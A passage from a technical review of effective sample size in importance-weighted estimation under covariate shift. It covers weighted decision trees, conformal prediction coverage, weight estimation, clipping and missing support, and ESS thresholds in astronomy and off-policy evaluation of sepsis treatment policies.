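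The trees' target error rose with the shift and with the number of coordinates, as ESS fell. With λ = 0.5 and 40 coordinates, a million observations have a population ESS of 45. But 39 of those coordinates, like the scanner in the earlier example, are irrelevant to the label, so a tree trained without weights would probably not get much worse. The experiment did not include such a tree, so it shows that a low ESS harms weighted training but not whether another method could have trained a good model on the source data.

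Their experiments on ten real datasets do include unweighted trees. Each dataset had up to 8,000 observations. To create a shift, they chose a random direction in the space of features and made observations far along it more likely to land in the training set, adjusting the strength until the relative ESS was below 0.01. Training sets held about half the data, so an ESS below 0.01 meant that about 4,000 observations counted as fewer than 40. They compared four set-ups:

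- all features and no weights
- all features and the true weights
- all features and weights estimated from the inputs
- a selected subset of features, with weights estimated from that subset

To select features, they repeatedly added the one that gave the most extra information about the label. They ran every dataset both as a regression problem and as a classification problem, where the task was to predict whether the label was above its median. The table gives the average test error divided by the error of the unweighted tree, so values above 1 mean that weighting increased the error.

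| Dataset | True weights | Estimated weights | Selected features, estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| cal housing, regression | 1.50 | 1.35 | 0.84 |
| abalone, regression | 1.42 | 1.25 | 0.92 |
| cpu act, regression | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| puma32H, regression | 2.24 | 1.45 | 1.77 |
| Median of ten, regression | 1.35 | 1.25 | 0.91 |
| Median of ten, classification | 1.27 | 1.21 | 0.94 |

True weights did worse than no weights in 19 of the 20 comparisons. The exception was cpu act in regression, where true weights roughly halved the error, though with a standard deviation as large as the average. Estimated weights did better than true weights in 19 of the 20. Maia Polo and Vicente attribute the damage to the small ESS and not to errors in the weights, which is reasonable, since true weights have no estimation error. The estimated weights probably did better because the fitting procedure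 penalises extreme values, which makes the weights flatter.

The way they chose the simulations strengthens this result. Out of 7,200, they kept the 75 for each dataset in which a tree trained on target data had the largest advantage over one trained on source data. Weighting with all the features failed even in these cases, where a correction had the most room to help.

The evidence that feature selection fixes the problem is weaker. Feature selection with estimated weights had a lower error than the unweighted tree in 15 of the 20 comparisons, but the same choice of simulations also makes the unweighted tree look worse than it would in a typical shift. Much of the rise in ESS also came from the design. Maia Polo and Vicente added columns of random noise to seven of the ten datasets to bring them up to 32 features, and removing those columns removes shift that didn't need correcting. In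 delta ailerons, 27 of the 32 features were noise, so on average about five sixths of the shift, measured by squared length, was in features unrelated to the label.

Feature selection changes the model as well as the weights. The experiment needed a fifth set-up, with selected features but no weights, to show how much of the improvement came from the higher ESS and how much from giving the tree fewer features. Maia Polo and Vicente chose trees because irrelevant features affect them little. This makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, particularly as the selection also dropped some of the original features.

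*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, a newer paper, also supports the advice to reduce the inputs before weighting. Its method learns a low-dimensional summary of the inputs that should keep everything relevant to the label, then computes the weights from that summary. Among four controlled variants tested on six synthetic and real datasets, the one that combined the learned summary with weights computed from it had the highest average accuracy. This result doesn't show that ESS predicts the gain in accuracy.

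### Coverage of prediction sets

Effective sample size (ESS) has its best experimental support in work on prediction sets, where the outcome is the share of target cases covered. Weighted conformal prediction keeps average coverage at the intended level under covariate shift, but any one sample can give a set that covers too much or too little. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) measured this variation over 5,000 random splits of data on aircraft wing noise. Coverage varied more across splits when the method used weights than when there was no shift, and the paper attributes the extra spread to the reduced ESS.

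Prinster, Liu and Saria (2022) tested that explanation directly in *JAWS*. Their method, JAW, refits the model once for each training observation, leaving that observation out, and builds an interval from the weighted errors on the omitted observations. They trained on 200 observations and tilted the test data until the ESS of the training data was about 50. For comparison, they ran the unweighted version on data with no shift, with the sample cut to the size given by the ESS formula.

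Over 1,000 repetitions on the wing data, the two histograms of coverage nearly coincided for both neural networks and random forests (averages of many decision trees). Coverage therefore varied about as much with the weighted observations as with the smaller number of observations given by ESS.

Other results in the same paper show the limits of this agreement. Prinster and colleagues tuned the shift in all five of their datasets to an ESS of about 50, yet the variance of coverage ranged from 0.0005 for neural networks on wave-energy data to 0.0030 for random forests on superconductor data (standard deviations of 2.2 and 5.5 percentage points). Fifty ordinary observations would give a standard deviation of roughly 4.2 points at the 90% level. Some of the difference may come from average coverage, which is not exactly 90% in every dataset, but a sixfold range in variance is large.

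The three shifts with equal ESS that Pournaderi compared show how such differences can arise when the weights are exactly right. With 2,000 source observations, each has an ESS of 875. At the 80% level, the variance of the coverage error corresponds to these numbers of target observations:

| Large weights fall on | n × variance of coverage error | Compared with what ESS implies | Equivalent target observations |
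|---|---|---|---|
| Large prediction errors | 0.410 | 12% above | 780 |
| Small prediction errors | 0.267 | 27% below | 1,200 |
| Neither | 0.366 | equal | 875 |

The variances over 20,000 simulated samples were close to these theoretical values. At the 90% level, the gaps widened to 19% above and 45% below.

These results don't conflict with the histograms in *JAWS*. A variance 12% higher means a spread only 6% wider, which would be hard to see in two overlapping histograms. The weights and errors on the wing data may also have been only weakly related. Together, the results and the histograms suggest that ESS predicts the spread of coverage at common levels fairly well when the weights are nearly unrelated to the size of the errors, but can be off by a factor of nearly two when they are related.

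The control variate helps here too. Pournaderi proves that a correction of this kind gives the lowest possible variance when the weights are known. In the three shifts above, it would reduce the variance by at most 8% at the 80% level. In a simulation of another shift, whose weights have a longer tail, it cut the variance from 0.721 to 0.579. However, the corrected set loses weighted conformal prediction's finite-sample guarantee of average coverage.

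### A good model whose risk cannot be measured

Maia Polo and Vicente's unweighted trees usually beat the weighted ones on the target, and theory explains when to expect this. A model is well specified if some setting of its parameters gives the true distribution of the label for every input. *Lecture 3* (Feng and Tian, 2024) gives an argument, which goes back to Shimodaira, that such a model doesn't need weights when the loss is the negative log-likelihood, which penalises a model for giving low probability to the label that occurs. No parameters have a lower expected loss at any input than the true ones, so the true parameters minimise the average loss whatever the distribution of the inputs. Unweighted training on the source therefore aims at the true parameters.

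Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, show how fast it gets there. For a broad class of well-specified models and a large enough sample, the extra target loss of the unweighted fit is at most a constant times

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) × log(d/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − 2δ, where d is the number of parameters. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices, which measure how precisely source and target inputs respectively pin down the parameters, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. They also prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor. The weights appear nowhere in the bound, and they can be unbounded.

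For linear regression with constant noise, the trace depends only on the average products of the inputs, so it grows far more slowly than E_Q[w²]. In the Gaussian example with 40 coordinates and λ = 0.5, the shift raises the trace from 40 to 50. For an unweighted fit to 10,000 source observations, the extra squared error on the target therefore rises from about 0.4% to about 0.5% of the noise variance, while the population relative ESS falls from 1 to 0.000045.

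Suppose the analyst wants to confirm this good result by reweighting another 10,000 source observations, which typically have an ESS of about 30. The squared errors of a linear model with normal noise have a variance of twice the squared noise variance, so the standard error of the reweighted risk is about √(2/30) ≈ 26% of the noise variance. The model's error is within 0.5% of the best possible, but the estimate is too noisy to distinguish it from a model that is 20% worse.

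Using the weights in training would lose this advantage, because the weighted fit would have to estimate 40 coefficients from a sample with an ESS of about 30. Even with four coordinates, where the relative ESS is 0.37, weighting triples the extra error of a large-sample fit, from 5/n to 15/n times the noise variance.

Shifts that make the population relative ESS zero can also be harmless to an unweighted fit. Cortes and colleagues showed importance weighting at its worst using a single input whose standard deviation is 1 in the source and 10 in the target. The trace in this example is 100, so a well-specified linear regression needs 100 times as many observations from the source as from the target for the same precision. Even so, 10,000 source observations are enough to bring the extra error down to 1% of the noise variance.

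All of this assumes that the model is well specified. Ge and colleagues argue that this is increasingly realistic because large modern models are flexible enough to approximate almost any true relationship. They also prove that when the model is misspecified, unweighted training can converge to the wrong answer, and weighted training is optimal in certain worst cases if the weights are bounded. They cite results for kernel methods, which fit smooth curves of no fixed form, where unweighted training is provably suboptimal and training with truncated weights is optimal if E_Q[w²] is finite. The cpu act dataset may be a practical example of misspecification, since weights improved its regression trees despite a relative ESS below 0.01.

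Raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1 gives a range of options between no weighting and full weighting. According to Zhang and colleagues, the best power depends on the severity of the shift, the tail of the weights, how accurately the weights are estimated, the noise in the labels and the degree of misspecification. ESS reflects the first two.

A model's specification is hardest to check where the source has the least data. Suppose a single input is normal with standard deviation 1 and has mean 0 in the source and 3 in the target, and the label is the input plus noise of variance 1. The population relative ESS is 0.0001, but a straight line fitted to 10,000 source observations predicts almost as well as possible on the target. If the relationship instead goes flat above 3, about 13 of the source observations lie beyond the bend, compared with half of the target. The same line then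 has an extra squared error of 0.0002 on the source and 0.5 on the target. The weights, and so the ESS, are the same in both cases. A hundred labelled target observations would usually be enough to tell the cases apart, since the squared error estimated from them would have a standard error of about 0.14 if the line were right.

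## When the weights are estimated or the assumptions fail

Effective sample size measures how uneven the supplied weights are, whether or not they are correct. Most of the examples so far used exact weights, but an analyst usually must estimate them by comparing the source inputs with the target inputs. The resulting ESS depends on the estimation method as well as the shift.

### Estimating the weights

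The most obvious way to get the weights is to estimate the two densities separately and divide one by the other. *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics* (2025), which weights biased private-agency data for use in Japanese labour statistics, warns that this is unreliable when there are many features. Dividing two estimates amplifies their errors, particularly where the denominator is small. The denominator is the source density, so the errors are worst for inputs that are scarce in the source, which also get the largest weights.

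A common alternative is to pool the source and target inputs and train a classifier to predict which sample each input came from. The odds that an input came from the target, adjusted for the sizes of the two samples, estimate its weight. Suppose the pool holds 900 common and 100 rare cases from the source, and 500 of each from the target. A rare case has odds of 500 to 100 of coming from the target, so its weight is 5. A common case has odds of 500 to 900, so its weight is 0.556.

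Other methods fit the ratio directly. In *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) write the weight function as a sum of bell-shaped bumps centred on target inputs. Their method, KLIEP (Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure), chooses the heights of the bumps to maximise the average of log w over the target inputs, while keeping the average weight over the source inputs at 1. This minimises the KL divergence from the target to the reweighted source. Least-squares fitting instead minimises the average squared difference between the fitted and true weights. It does not need to know the true weights, because the only term it cannot compute does not depend on the fitted weights.

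Kernel mean matching assigns a weight to each source observation directly, without estimating a weight function. It chooses the weights so that the weighted source inputs and the target inputs have nearly the same averages over a rich family of functions. Sugiyama and colleagues point out that an analyst cannot tune its settings by ordinary cross-validation, because it gives no weight for a new input.

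*Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that importance weighting often degrades on high-dimensional data and deep networks. Its method estimates the weights from the network's hidden-layer outputs or losses and updates them throughout training. With weights computed this way, a high ESS may only mean that those outputs or losses don't reflect part of the shift.

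### Even weights from cautious fitting

Every flexible method needs a limit on how far the weights can vary, or a few source points may receive very large weights by chance. KLIEP, for example, allows a penalty or an upper bound on the heights of its kernel functions, and either one also tends to raise ESS.

The same data can give a reassuring ESS or an alarming one, depending on how the weights are estimated. Enabe and Provasi compared methods on six real shifts, one between early and late records of a Portuguese bank's marketing calls and five between the census incomes of pairs of US states. With default settings, KLIEP and a variant of least-squares fitting gave a relative ESS of about 0.97 on every shift, while a logistic-regression classifier gave between 0.09 and 0.28. The first two, both kernel methods, had learned nearly constant weights, but an analyst who saw only the 0.97 might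 conclude that the source and target were almost identical. Tuning the width of the kernels might have helped, and the classifier's weights may not be right either.

Enabe and Provasi also fitted a neural network to 10,000 draws each from two normal distributions whose means differed by 1.5 or 2 standard deviations. The fitted weights had a relative ESS of 0.142 and 0.043, compared with population values of 0.105 and 0.018. They attribute the gap to the network, which underestimated the largest weights. The finite sample probably explains most of it, since even the exact weights would typically give about 0.12 and 0.035 with 10,000 draws. Capping the largest weights raised the values to 0.164 and 0.060, which Enabe and Provasi count as an improvement, although both values moved further from the population ones.

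### Clipping, flattening and a chosen effective sample size

Analysts often even out the weights by clipping, which caps the largest ones, or by flattening, which raises all of them to a power between 0 and 1. Both reduce the variance of the estimate and add bias.

Take the 90/10 example with the model that errs on 40% of rare cases and never on common ones, so that the target risk is 0.20. Flattening the weights to their square roots changes them from 0.556 and 5 to 0.745 and 2.236. The 900 common cases now have a total weight of 671 and the 100 rare cases a total of 224. The squared flattened weights are just the original weights, which add up to 1,000, so

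ESS = (671 + 224)² / 1,000 = 800

ESS rises from 360 to 800, but the rare cases' share of the weight falls from a half to a quarter. The self-normalised estimate is therefore 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10, half the true risk.

The table compares this with other choices for the same model and 1,000 source observations. The last column gives KLIEP's criterion, which is the average log weight over target inputs after scaling the weights to average 1 over the source.

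| Weights | ESS | Rare cases' share | Estimated risk | Standard error | Average log weight on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 360 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.027 | 0.51 |
| Capped at 3 | 543 | 0.375 | 0.15 | 0.021 | 0.48 |
| Square roots | 800 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.015 | 0.37 |
| All equal | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.006 | 0 |

ESS rises and the standard error falls as the estimate gets worse. An analyst who chose the set of weights with the highest ESS would always choose no weighting. The average log weight ranks the sets of weights correctly here, and computing it requires only held-out target inputs.

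An ESS of 800 is accurate for a different target, in which a quarter of cases are rare. More data will not help, because the estimate converges to 0.10. *Amortized ratio-estimation importance sampling and localized simulation-based calibration for intractable likelihoods* (2026) notes that a clipped estimate can still converge if the number of clipped weights grows slowly enough with the sample size. But it converges to the value implied by the fitted weights, so clipping does not remove the error in the fit.

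Flattening can still be worthwhile in a small sample. In this example, the large-sample formulas give the square-root weights the lower mean squared error when there are fewer than about 50 source observations. The bias also depends on the model. If the model's error rate is 20% in both groups, flattening adds no bias and reduces the standard error from 0.021 to 0.014. The ESS is the same for both models, so it can't be used to tell whether flattening did harm.

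Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, let the analyst set a minimum relative ESS. They weight the data to remove correlations between features, so that they can judge how important each feature is to a prediction. Their procedure lowers the largest weights and spreads the excess evenly over the remaining observations until the relative ESS reaches the minimum. In their simulations, a high minimum gave better predictions and a low one made it easier to identify the features that mattered. In the 90/10 example, a minimum of 0.5 would lower the rare cases' weight from 5 to 4, raise the common cases' weight to 0.667 and give an estimated risk of 0.16. The resulting ESS of 500 does not measure the shift, because the analyst chose it, so the ESS to report is the one from before the adjustment.

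According to Zhang and colleagues, analysts usually choose the power used to flatten the weights with a criterion similar to AIC (a score that trades a model's fit against its complexity) or with importance-weighted cross-validation. Cross-validation scores each candidate with the full weights, so a very low ESS makes the scores noisy just when the choice matters most. Zhang and colleagues instead fit a linear model at several powers, from no weighting to full weighting, and average the fits in proportions chosen using the labelled source data and the unlabelled target inputs. They prove that when the model is misspecified, this does as well in large samples as the best possible average. When the model is well specified, the proportions concentrate near the unweighted fit.

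Their method is for training a model, and the power of the weights that is best for training may be bad for estimating risk. Even a model that needs no weights in training can have different error rates on the source and the target if some kinds of input are harder to predict than others.

### Estimated weights that beat the true ones

Estimating the weights can also make a risk estimate more precise than using the true weights. Suppose a large set of unlabelled records shows that half of the target cases are rare, and the analyst takes the source proportions from the 1,000 labelled observations. If that sample contains 120 rare cases, the estimated weights are 0.5/0.88 = 0.568 for common cases and 0.5/0.12 = 4.17 for rare ones. If the sample error rates exactly match the true rates of 10% on common cases and 40% on rare ones, the estimate is 0.25, which is the true risk. The true weights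 gave 0.289 for the plain estimate and 0.265 for the self-normalised one. Unlike the true weights, the estimated weights correct for the surplus of rare cases in this sample.

The gain depends on the model. These are the loss-specific ESS values in large samples for the three models from the derivation of the formula, each with a target risk of 0.20:

| Where the model errs | Usual ESS | Loss-specific ESS, true weights | Loss-specific ESS, estimated weights |
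|---|---|---|---|
| Only on rare cases | 360 | 225 | 267 |
| Evenly | 360 | 360 | 360 |
| Only on common cases | 360 | 900 | 2,400 |

The usual ESS can therefore be far too conservative. The last column applies when the target proportions are known exactly. Estimating them from N unlabelled target inputs adds 0.04/N to the variance for the first and last models, so the estimated weights are better only if N is above 360.

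Pournaderi proves a more general version for parametric weight models and traces the effect to a 2003 paper by Hirano, Imbens and Ridder on inverse-probability weighting. In one example, the source and target are normal distributions with different means, and the analyst estimates the difference between the means. If the source mean comes from a separate sample, estimating the difference always adds variance. If it comes from the inputs of the labelled observations, estimating the difference lowers the variance whenever the target sample is larger than the labelled one.

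ESS treats the weights as fixed, so it cannot reflect either effect. A bootstrap that resamples the losses but keeps the original weights has the same problem. Pournaderi shows that its error bars are too narrow when the weights come from separate data, and too wide when they come from the labelled inputs and a large target sample. Recomputing the weights in every resample corrects both errors.

Research on treatment effects has studied the question in more detail, using the reciprocal of the propensity score as the weight. The propensity score is the probability that a person with given characteristics receives the treatment they received. In the simulations of *Semi-supervised learning and the question of true versus estimated propensity scores* (2020), weighting by the true scores gave a higher variance than weighting by estimated ones. Variance was lowest when the true scores were the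 only input to a model of who was treated, so knowing them still helped.

*On true versus estimated propensity scores for treatment effect estimation* (2023) shows that the true scores can still have lower variance than the estimated ones for some treatment probabilities when the average outcome is zero both with and without treatment. The group sizes then have no effect on the average outcome, so correcting for them only adds noise. If either average is far enough from zero, the estimated scores have lower variance at every treatment probability.

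### Part of the target is missing from the source

Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, distinguish thin overlap from missing support. More source data improves the estimate when overlap is thin, but when support is missing, no amount of source data will determine the target risk and the analyst can only bound it.

Suppose the source contains no rare cases, half of the target is rare, and the model is wrong on 10% of common cases. The target risk is between 0.05, if the model is always right on rare cases, and 0.55, if it is always wrong. More source data makes the 10% estimate more precise but leaves the 0.50 gap between the bounds. Further assumptions can narrow the gap. Chen and colleagues describe a method that limits how quickly average outcomes can change between similar inputs and uses linear programming to find the tightest bounds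 consistent with that limit.

ESS is at its maximum, as in the missed-point example. If the scale of the weights were known, an average of 0.5 would show that half of the target is missing. The average of fitted weights can't show this if the method makes it 1, as KLIEP does, or if the analyst rescales the weights afterwards.

*Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that the plain reweighted risk is always too low when part of the target lies outside the source's support and every loss is positive, because it omits the loss on that part. A self-normalised estimate can be wrong in either direction, because it treats the missing part as if it resembled the rest.

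Fang and colleagues illustrate the problem with four squares in a two-by-two grid. The source covers the two on the left and the target covers all four, so every weight is 1/2. The top-left square has one label and the bottom-left square has the other. They trained a classifier on 200 weighted source points, using one labelled target point from each square to estimate the weights. If the labels on the right match those on the left, weighting works well. If the labels on the right are swapped, weighting does worse than training on the four target points alone, and in theory its accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing. In both cases the true weights are equal, so the ESS is at its maximum.

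Their remedy, generalised importance weighting, handles the two parts of the target separately:

1. A one-class support vector machine, which learns the outline of a dataset, splits the labelled target points into those inside and those outside the source's support.
2. The points inside help to estimate weights for the source data, as usual.
3. The points outside contribute their losses directly, without weights.
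4. The method adds the two average losses in proportion to the share of target points in each part.

In their experiments this did better than ordinary weighting whenever part of the target lay outside the source. It requires labelled target data from the missing part, which a hospital with only unlabelled patient records doesn't have. The hospital can instead report bounds or restrict its estimate to the kinds of patients the source covers.

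Missing support can also be hard to detect. Fang and colleagues note that standard two-sample tests are not good at this, because they give a positive result for any shift, whether or not some inputs are missing.

### The labels have changed

In the 90/10 example, suppose the covariate shift assumption fails, and the model is wrong on 60% of the target's rare cases but only 40% of the source's. The target risk is then 0.30, while the reweighted estimate is still about 0.20. ESS is still 360, because the weights don't depend on the labels.

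Enabe and Provasi provide suggestive evidence from their six real shifts. For each shift, they computed an upper bound on the target error rate that was supposed to hold 95% of the time, and checked it over ten random repetitions. The table groups the shifts by how much the proportion of positive labels changed.

| Change in the proportion of positive labels | How often the bound held |
|---|---|
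| About 0 (three shifts) | 100% |
| 0.06 | 40% |
| 0.14 | 30% |
| 0.42 (8.7% to 50.6%, bank records) | 0% |

The paper concludes that the covariate shift assumption failed in the last three rows. That is plausible, but a change in the proportion of positive labels does not prove it. If 10% of common patients and 40% of rare ones deteriorate, the overall proportion rises from 13% in the source to 25% in the target under pure covariate shift. The bound also relied on estimated weights, which Enabe and Provasi capped at 5, and errors in those weights could have caused some of the failures.

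### Checks that use more than the weights

An average weight far from 1 can indicate missing support or an error in the scale or shape of the weights, but only if the analyst has not rescaled the weights to average 1. In the 90/10 example, the square-root weights average 0.894. After rescaling to 0.833 and 2.5, they average 1 but still give an estimated risk of 0.10.

Comparing the weighted source inputs with the target inputs is more informative. With the square-root weights, rare cases make up 25% of the weighted source but 50% of the target. The comparison also reveals a missing group, whose share of the weighted source is 0% however the analyst scales the weights.

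Agreement on a few averages does not show that the weights are right. Enabe and Provasi fitted weights for two normal distributions whose means differed by half a standard deviation. The fitted weights averaged 1, the weighted source matched the target's mean and mean square, and the ESS was within 20% of its true value. Yet the fitted weights differed from the true ones by 0.127 on the paper's measure of error, more than twice its preset limit of 0.05. Adding the matching conditions as constraints in the fitting reduced the error to 0.080. The resulting risk estimates were accurate in all 100 test runs, at this shift and a larger one. This was partly because the loss was a quadratic function of the input, so matching the mean and mean square was enough. Matching them does not guarantee accurate estimates for other losses.

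Comparing features one at a time can also miss combinations of them. Suppose that half of the target patients have both diabetes and heart disease and the other half have neither, but in the weighted source each condition affects half of the patients independently of the other. The share of patients with each condition matches, but only 25% of the weighted source patients have both. If the model is wrong on 40% of patients with both conditions and on no one else, the estimated risk is 0.10 and the true risk is 0.20. Comparing inputs also cannot reveal a change in the labels or in something that neither dataset records.

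Detecting changed labels requires labelled target data. Pournaderi's proposed test compares the weighted distribution of the model's errors on the source with the unweighted distribution of its errors on a small labelled target sample. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If the weights are right and covariate shift holds, the gap should be no larger than expected by chance. A larger gap indicates that at least one of these conditions is false, but not which one.

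The test has little power when there are few target labels. In the 90/10 example, the true error rate is 0.20 and the square-root weights give an estimate of 0.10. A test at the 5% level that compares only the error rates, using 100 labelled target observations, would detect this difference about two times in three. For the estimate of 0.16, which came from requiring a relative ESS of 0.5, the same test would detect the difference only about one time in seven.

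A larger sample will not reveal every change in the labels. For example, if a forecast that used to be too low is now too high by the same amount, and the analyst records only the size of the error, the distribution of recorded errors does not change. The reweighted risk is then still correct for a loss that depends only on the size of the error, but it would be wrong for one that penalises overestimates more heavily than underestimates.

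## Thresholds in use, and how they have held up

Many analysts distrust a reweighted estimate when its ESS falls below a cut-off. Some cut-offs are conventions, and a few are calculated from the precision that the question needs. Some methods for training machine-learning models instead use ESS to set the size of each update. Checks against the true answer are rare, because an analyst who knew the answer for the target distribution would not need to reweight.

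### A convention and a derivation

The best-known convention comes from particle filtering, where programs commonly resample the particles when ESS falls below n/2. Since ESS = n/(1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, this happens when the standard deviation exceeds the mean. The rule is a compromise, because resampling adds random error but waiting too long leaves most particles with hardly any weight.

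An analyst with a fixed dataset has to decide whether an estimate is precise enough, and a fraction of n cannot settle that. If the weights are right and unrelated to the losses, the ESS needed for a given standard error is Var_P(L) divided by the square of that standard error. For error rates, this gives:

| Error rate to estimate | Standard error needed | ESS needed | n if relative ESS is 0.5 | n if relative ESS is 0.01 |
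|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 20% | 5 points | 64 | 128 | 6,400 |
| About 20% | 0.5 points | 6,400 | 12,800 | 640,000 |
| About 1% | 0.1 points | 9,900 | 19,800 | 990,000 |

A hundred observations with a relative ESS of 0.5 just meet the n/2 rule but are too few for any row of the table, while a million observations with a relative ESS of 0.01 fall far short of the rule but are enough for every row.

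Thomas, Denault and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World*, used Norwegian prostate cancer records to estimate how strongly a blood marker predicts death within ten years. They over-sampled older men, reweighted the sample to match the original mix of ages, and compared the result with the estimate from the original records. As the dataset grew from 100 men to 81,429, relative ESS fell, but ESS itself rose and the error shrank. A cut-off on relative ESS would have been most likely to reject the largest samples, which gave the most accurate estimates.

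Astronomers have used ESS with and without a cut-off. In *Estimation of cosmological parameters using adaptive importance sampling*, Wraith, Kilbinger and colleagues (2009) improved their source distribution in rounds and monitored ESS and perplexity. They saw no need for a formal stopping rule, and suggested stopping when further rounds bring no significant improvement. They compared their estimates with those from a slower, established method and found them similar.

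Gravitational-wave astronomy, by contrast, has a threshold that follows from a calculation. Detectors pick up heavy, nearby black-hole mergers more easily than light, distant ones. To infer the population of mergers from K detections, astronomers need a, the fraction of mergers in a proposed population that the detectors would find. They estimate a by adding n simulated signals to the data, recording which ones the search finds, and reweighting those towards the proposed population. The likelihood of the K detections contains the factor 1/aᴷ, so a 1% error in a shifts the log-likelihood by about 0.01K.

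The estimate of a is a plain average, so its relative variance is 1/ESS − 1/n, as in the identity for the average weight given earlier. Call the reciprocal N_eff. It is close to ESS when ESS is much smaller than n. In 2019 the astronomer Will Farr allowed for the uncertainty by averaging 1/aᴷ over a normal distribution centred on the estimate â, with standard deviation σ. Setting the derivative of the log of the integrand to zero gives

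a² − âa + Kσ² = 0

which has two distinct real solutions only if â² > 4Kσ². Since N_eff is â²/σ², the condition is N_eff > 4K. If it fails, the integrand has no peak near the estimate, and implausibly small values of a dominate the average.

A likelihood estimate that meets the condition can still be imprecise. With 100 detections and an N_eff of 400, the log-likelihood has a standard error of 100/√400 = 5, enough to change the likelihood by a factor of about 150. Later analyses often limit the variance of the estimated log-likelihood instead, typically to about 1. Counting only the error in a, this requires an N_eff of K² for K detections, or 10,000 for 100. That limit is cautious, because two similar populations reweighted from the same simulated signals share much of their error, which cancels when their likelihoods are compared. Under either rule, the required N_eff grows with the number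 of detections, so a set of simulated signals that is ample for ten detections may be far too small for 300, even with the same ESS.

### Treatment policies and patient records

Off-policy evaluation of a medical treatment policy estimates how patients would have fared under the policy, using the records of patients whom clinicians treated in their own way. Each patient's weight is a product of ratios, one per treatment decision. Each ratio is the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment the patient received, divided by the probability that clinicians would choose it. Over long stays, the weights become very uneven. For example, if the new policy recommends exactly one treatment at each decision and clinicians choose that treatment 70% of the time, they follow the policy through a whole stay of 13 decisions only about 1% of the time.

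Much of this work uses sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as its test case. In 2018 a research team published the AI Clinician, a system that learned from intensive-care records how much fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), who included three of the AI Clinician's developers, examined how far such records can support a learned policy in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. They trained their own sepsis policy on 80% of 19,275 patients and tested it on the other 3,855.

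On average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients had a non-zero weight. Gottesman and colleagues call this count the effective sample size. The usual formula gives at most this number, and less if the non-zero weights differ. Even under a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment, only 167 patients had a non-zero weight. In this cohort 21% of patients died, so a mortality estimate from 25 randomly chosen patients would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The 25 were also unrepresentative, staying for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for the whole cohort.

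Reweighting the same records made a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors look better than every alternative, including the clinicians' own practice. Only patients who received neither treatment kept any weight, and they were less ill than the other patients. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) gives a similar comparison, in which a zero-drug policy appears to beat both the clinicians and the AI Clinician. In principle, the weights correct for the difference in illness by counting the few severely ill, untreated patients very heavily. If the records contain no such patients, the estimate fails as it does when a sample misses a heavily weighted point, and ESS need not fall.

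*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) defended the AI Clinician's use of weighted estimates. It conceded that off-policy evaluation is very difficult and that one can infer little where the AI's policy differs from the clinicians'. Gottesman and colleagues had advised researchers to make sure ESS is large enough and to prefer policies close to what clinicians already do, but gave no minimum ESS.

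Later studies have had to choose their own thresholds. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared policies that make a decision every 1, 2, 4 or 8 hours, using 18,377 intensive-care stays. They kept 15% of the stays for choosing among candidate policies and another 15% for the final test. For one family of policies, they required an ESS of at least 40, 60, 145 or 275, depending on the time step of the evaluation data, and picked the candidate with the highest estimated survival among those that met the minimum. They say they set these cut-offs by hand because no standard criterion exists.

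The cut-offs follow the attainable ESS, which reached about 80 with one-hour steps and over 350 with eight-hour steps, but the precision needed to compare survival rates does not depend on the time step. With survival near 94%, an ESS of 40 implies a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points, and an ESS of 275 implies about 1.4. Most of the apparent gains over the clinicians' 94.1% survival rate were under 3 points.

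A cut-off was still needed, because estimated survival was close to 100% where ESS was smallest and declined as ESS rose. Chance alone can produce this pattern. If 94% of patients survive, an estimate that depends on ten patients has about an even chance of being exactly 100%. Anyone who picks the policy with the highest estimate will therefore tend to pick one with a small ESS.

The cut-offs did not hold up well on the test data. In that first family, 2 of the 16 selected policies had an ESS below the cut-off. In a second family, which used a neural network to imitate the clinicians during training, 9 of 16 did. One policy that had met a cut-off of 70 had an ESS of 2.2 on the test data, where its estimated survival was 96.9%. Sun and Tang estimated the clinicians' treatment probabilities separately for each portion of the data, which may explain part of the drop.

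Of the 32 confidence intervals for survival on the test data, 29 included the clinicians' figure. Some intervals were narrower than the ESS would suggest. One policy with an ESS of 48 had an interval from 93.5% to 97.9%, or about 2 points either way, whereas 48 unweighted patients would give about 6. The estimator may be more precise than the ESS implies because it rescales the weights separately at each time step. Alternatively, the bootstrap interval may be too narrow because nearly all the heavily weighted patients survived. It is impossible to tell from the records which explanation is right, because nobody treated these patients according to the new policies.

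Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, used a relative threshold of 10% of the sample. In a study of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea, Rhee found an ESS of 93.6, or 0.21% of the patients, and ruled out reweighting. Rhee credits the threshold to a 2007 paper by Kang and Schafer on estimates from incomplete data. *Comment* (2007), a published response to that paper, shows that the weights in its simulation varied enormously and that the resulting estimates were skewed and erratic. This is a good reason to distrust very uneven weights, but it does not justify 10% in particular.

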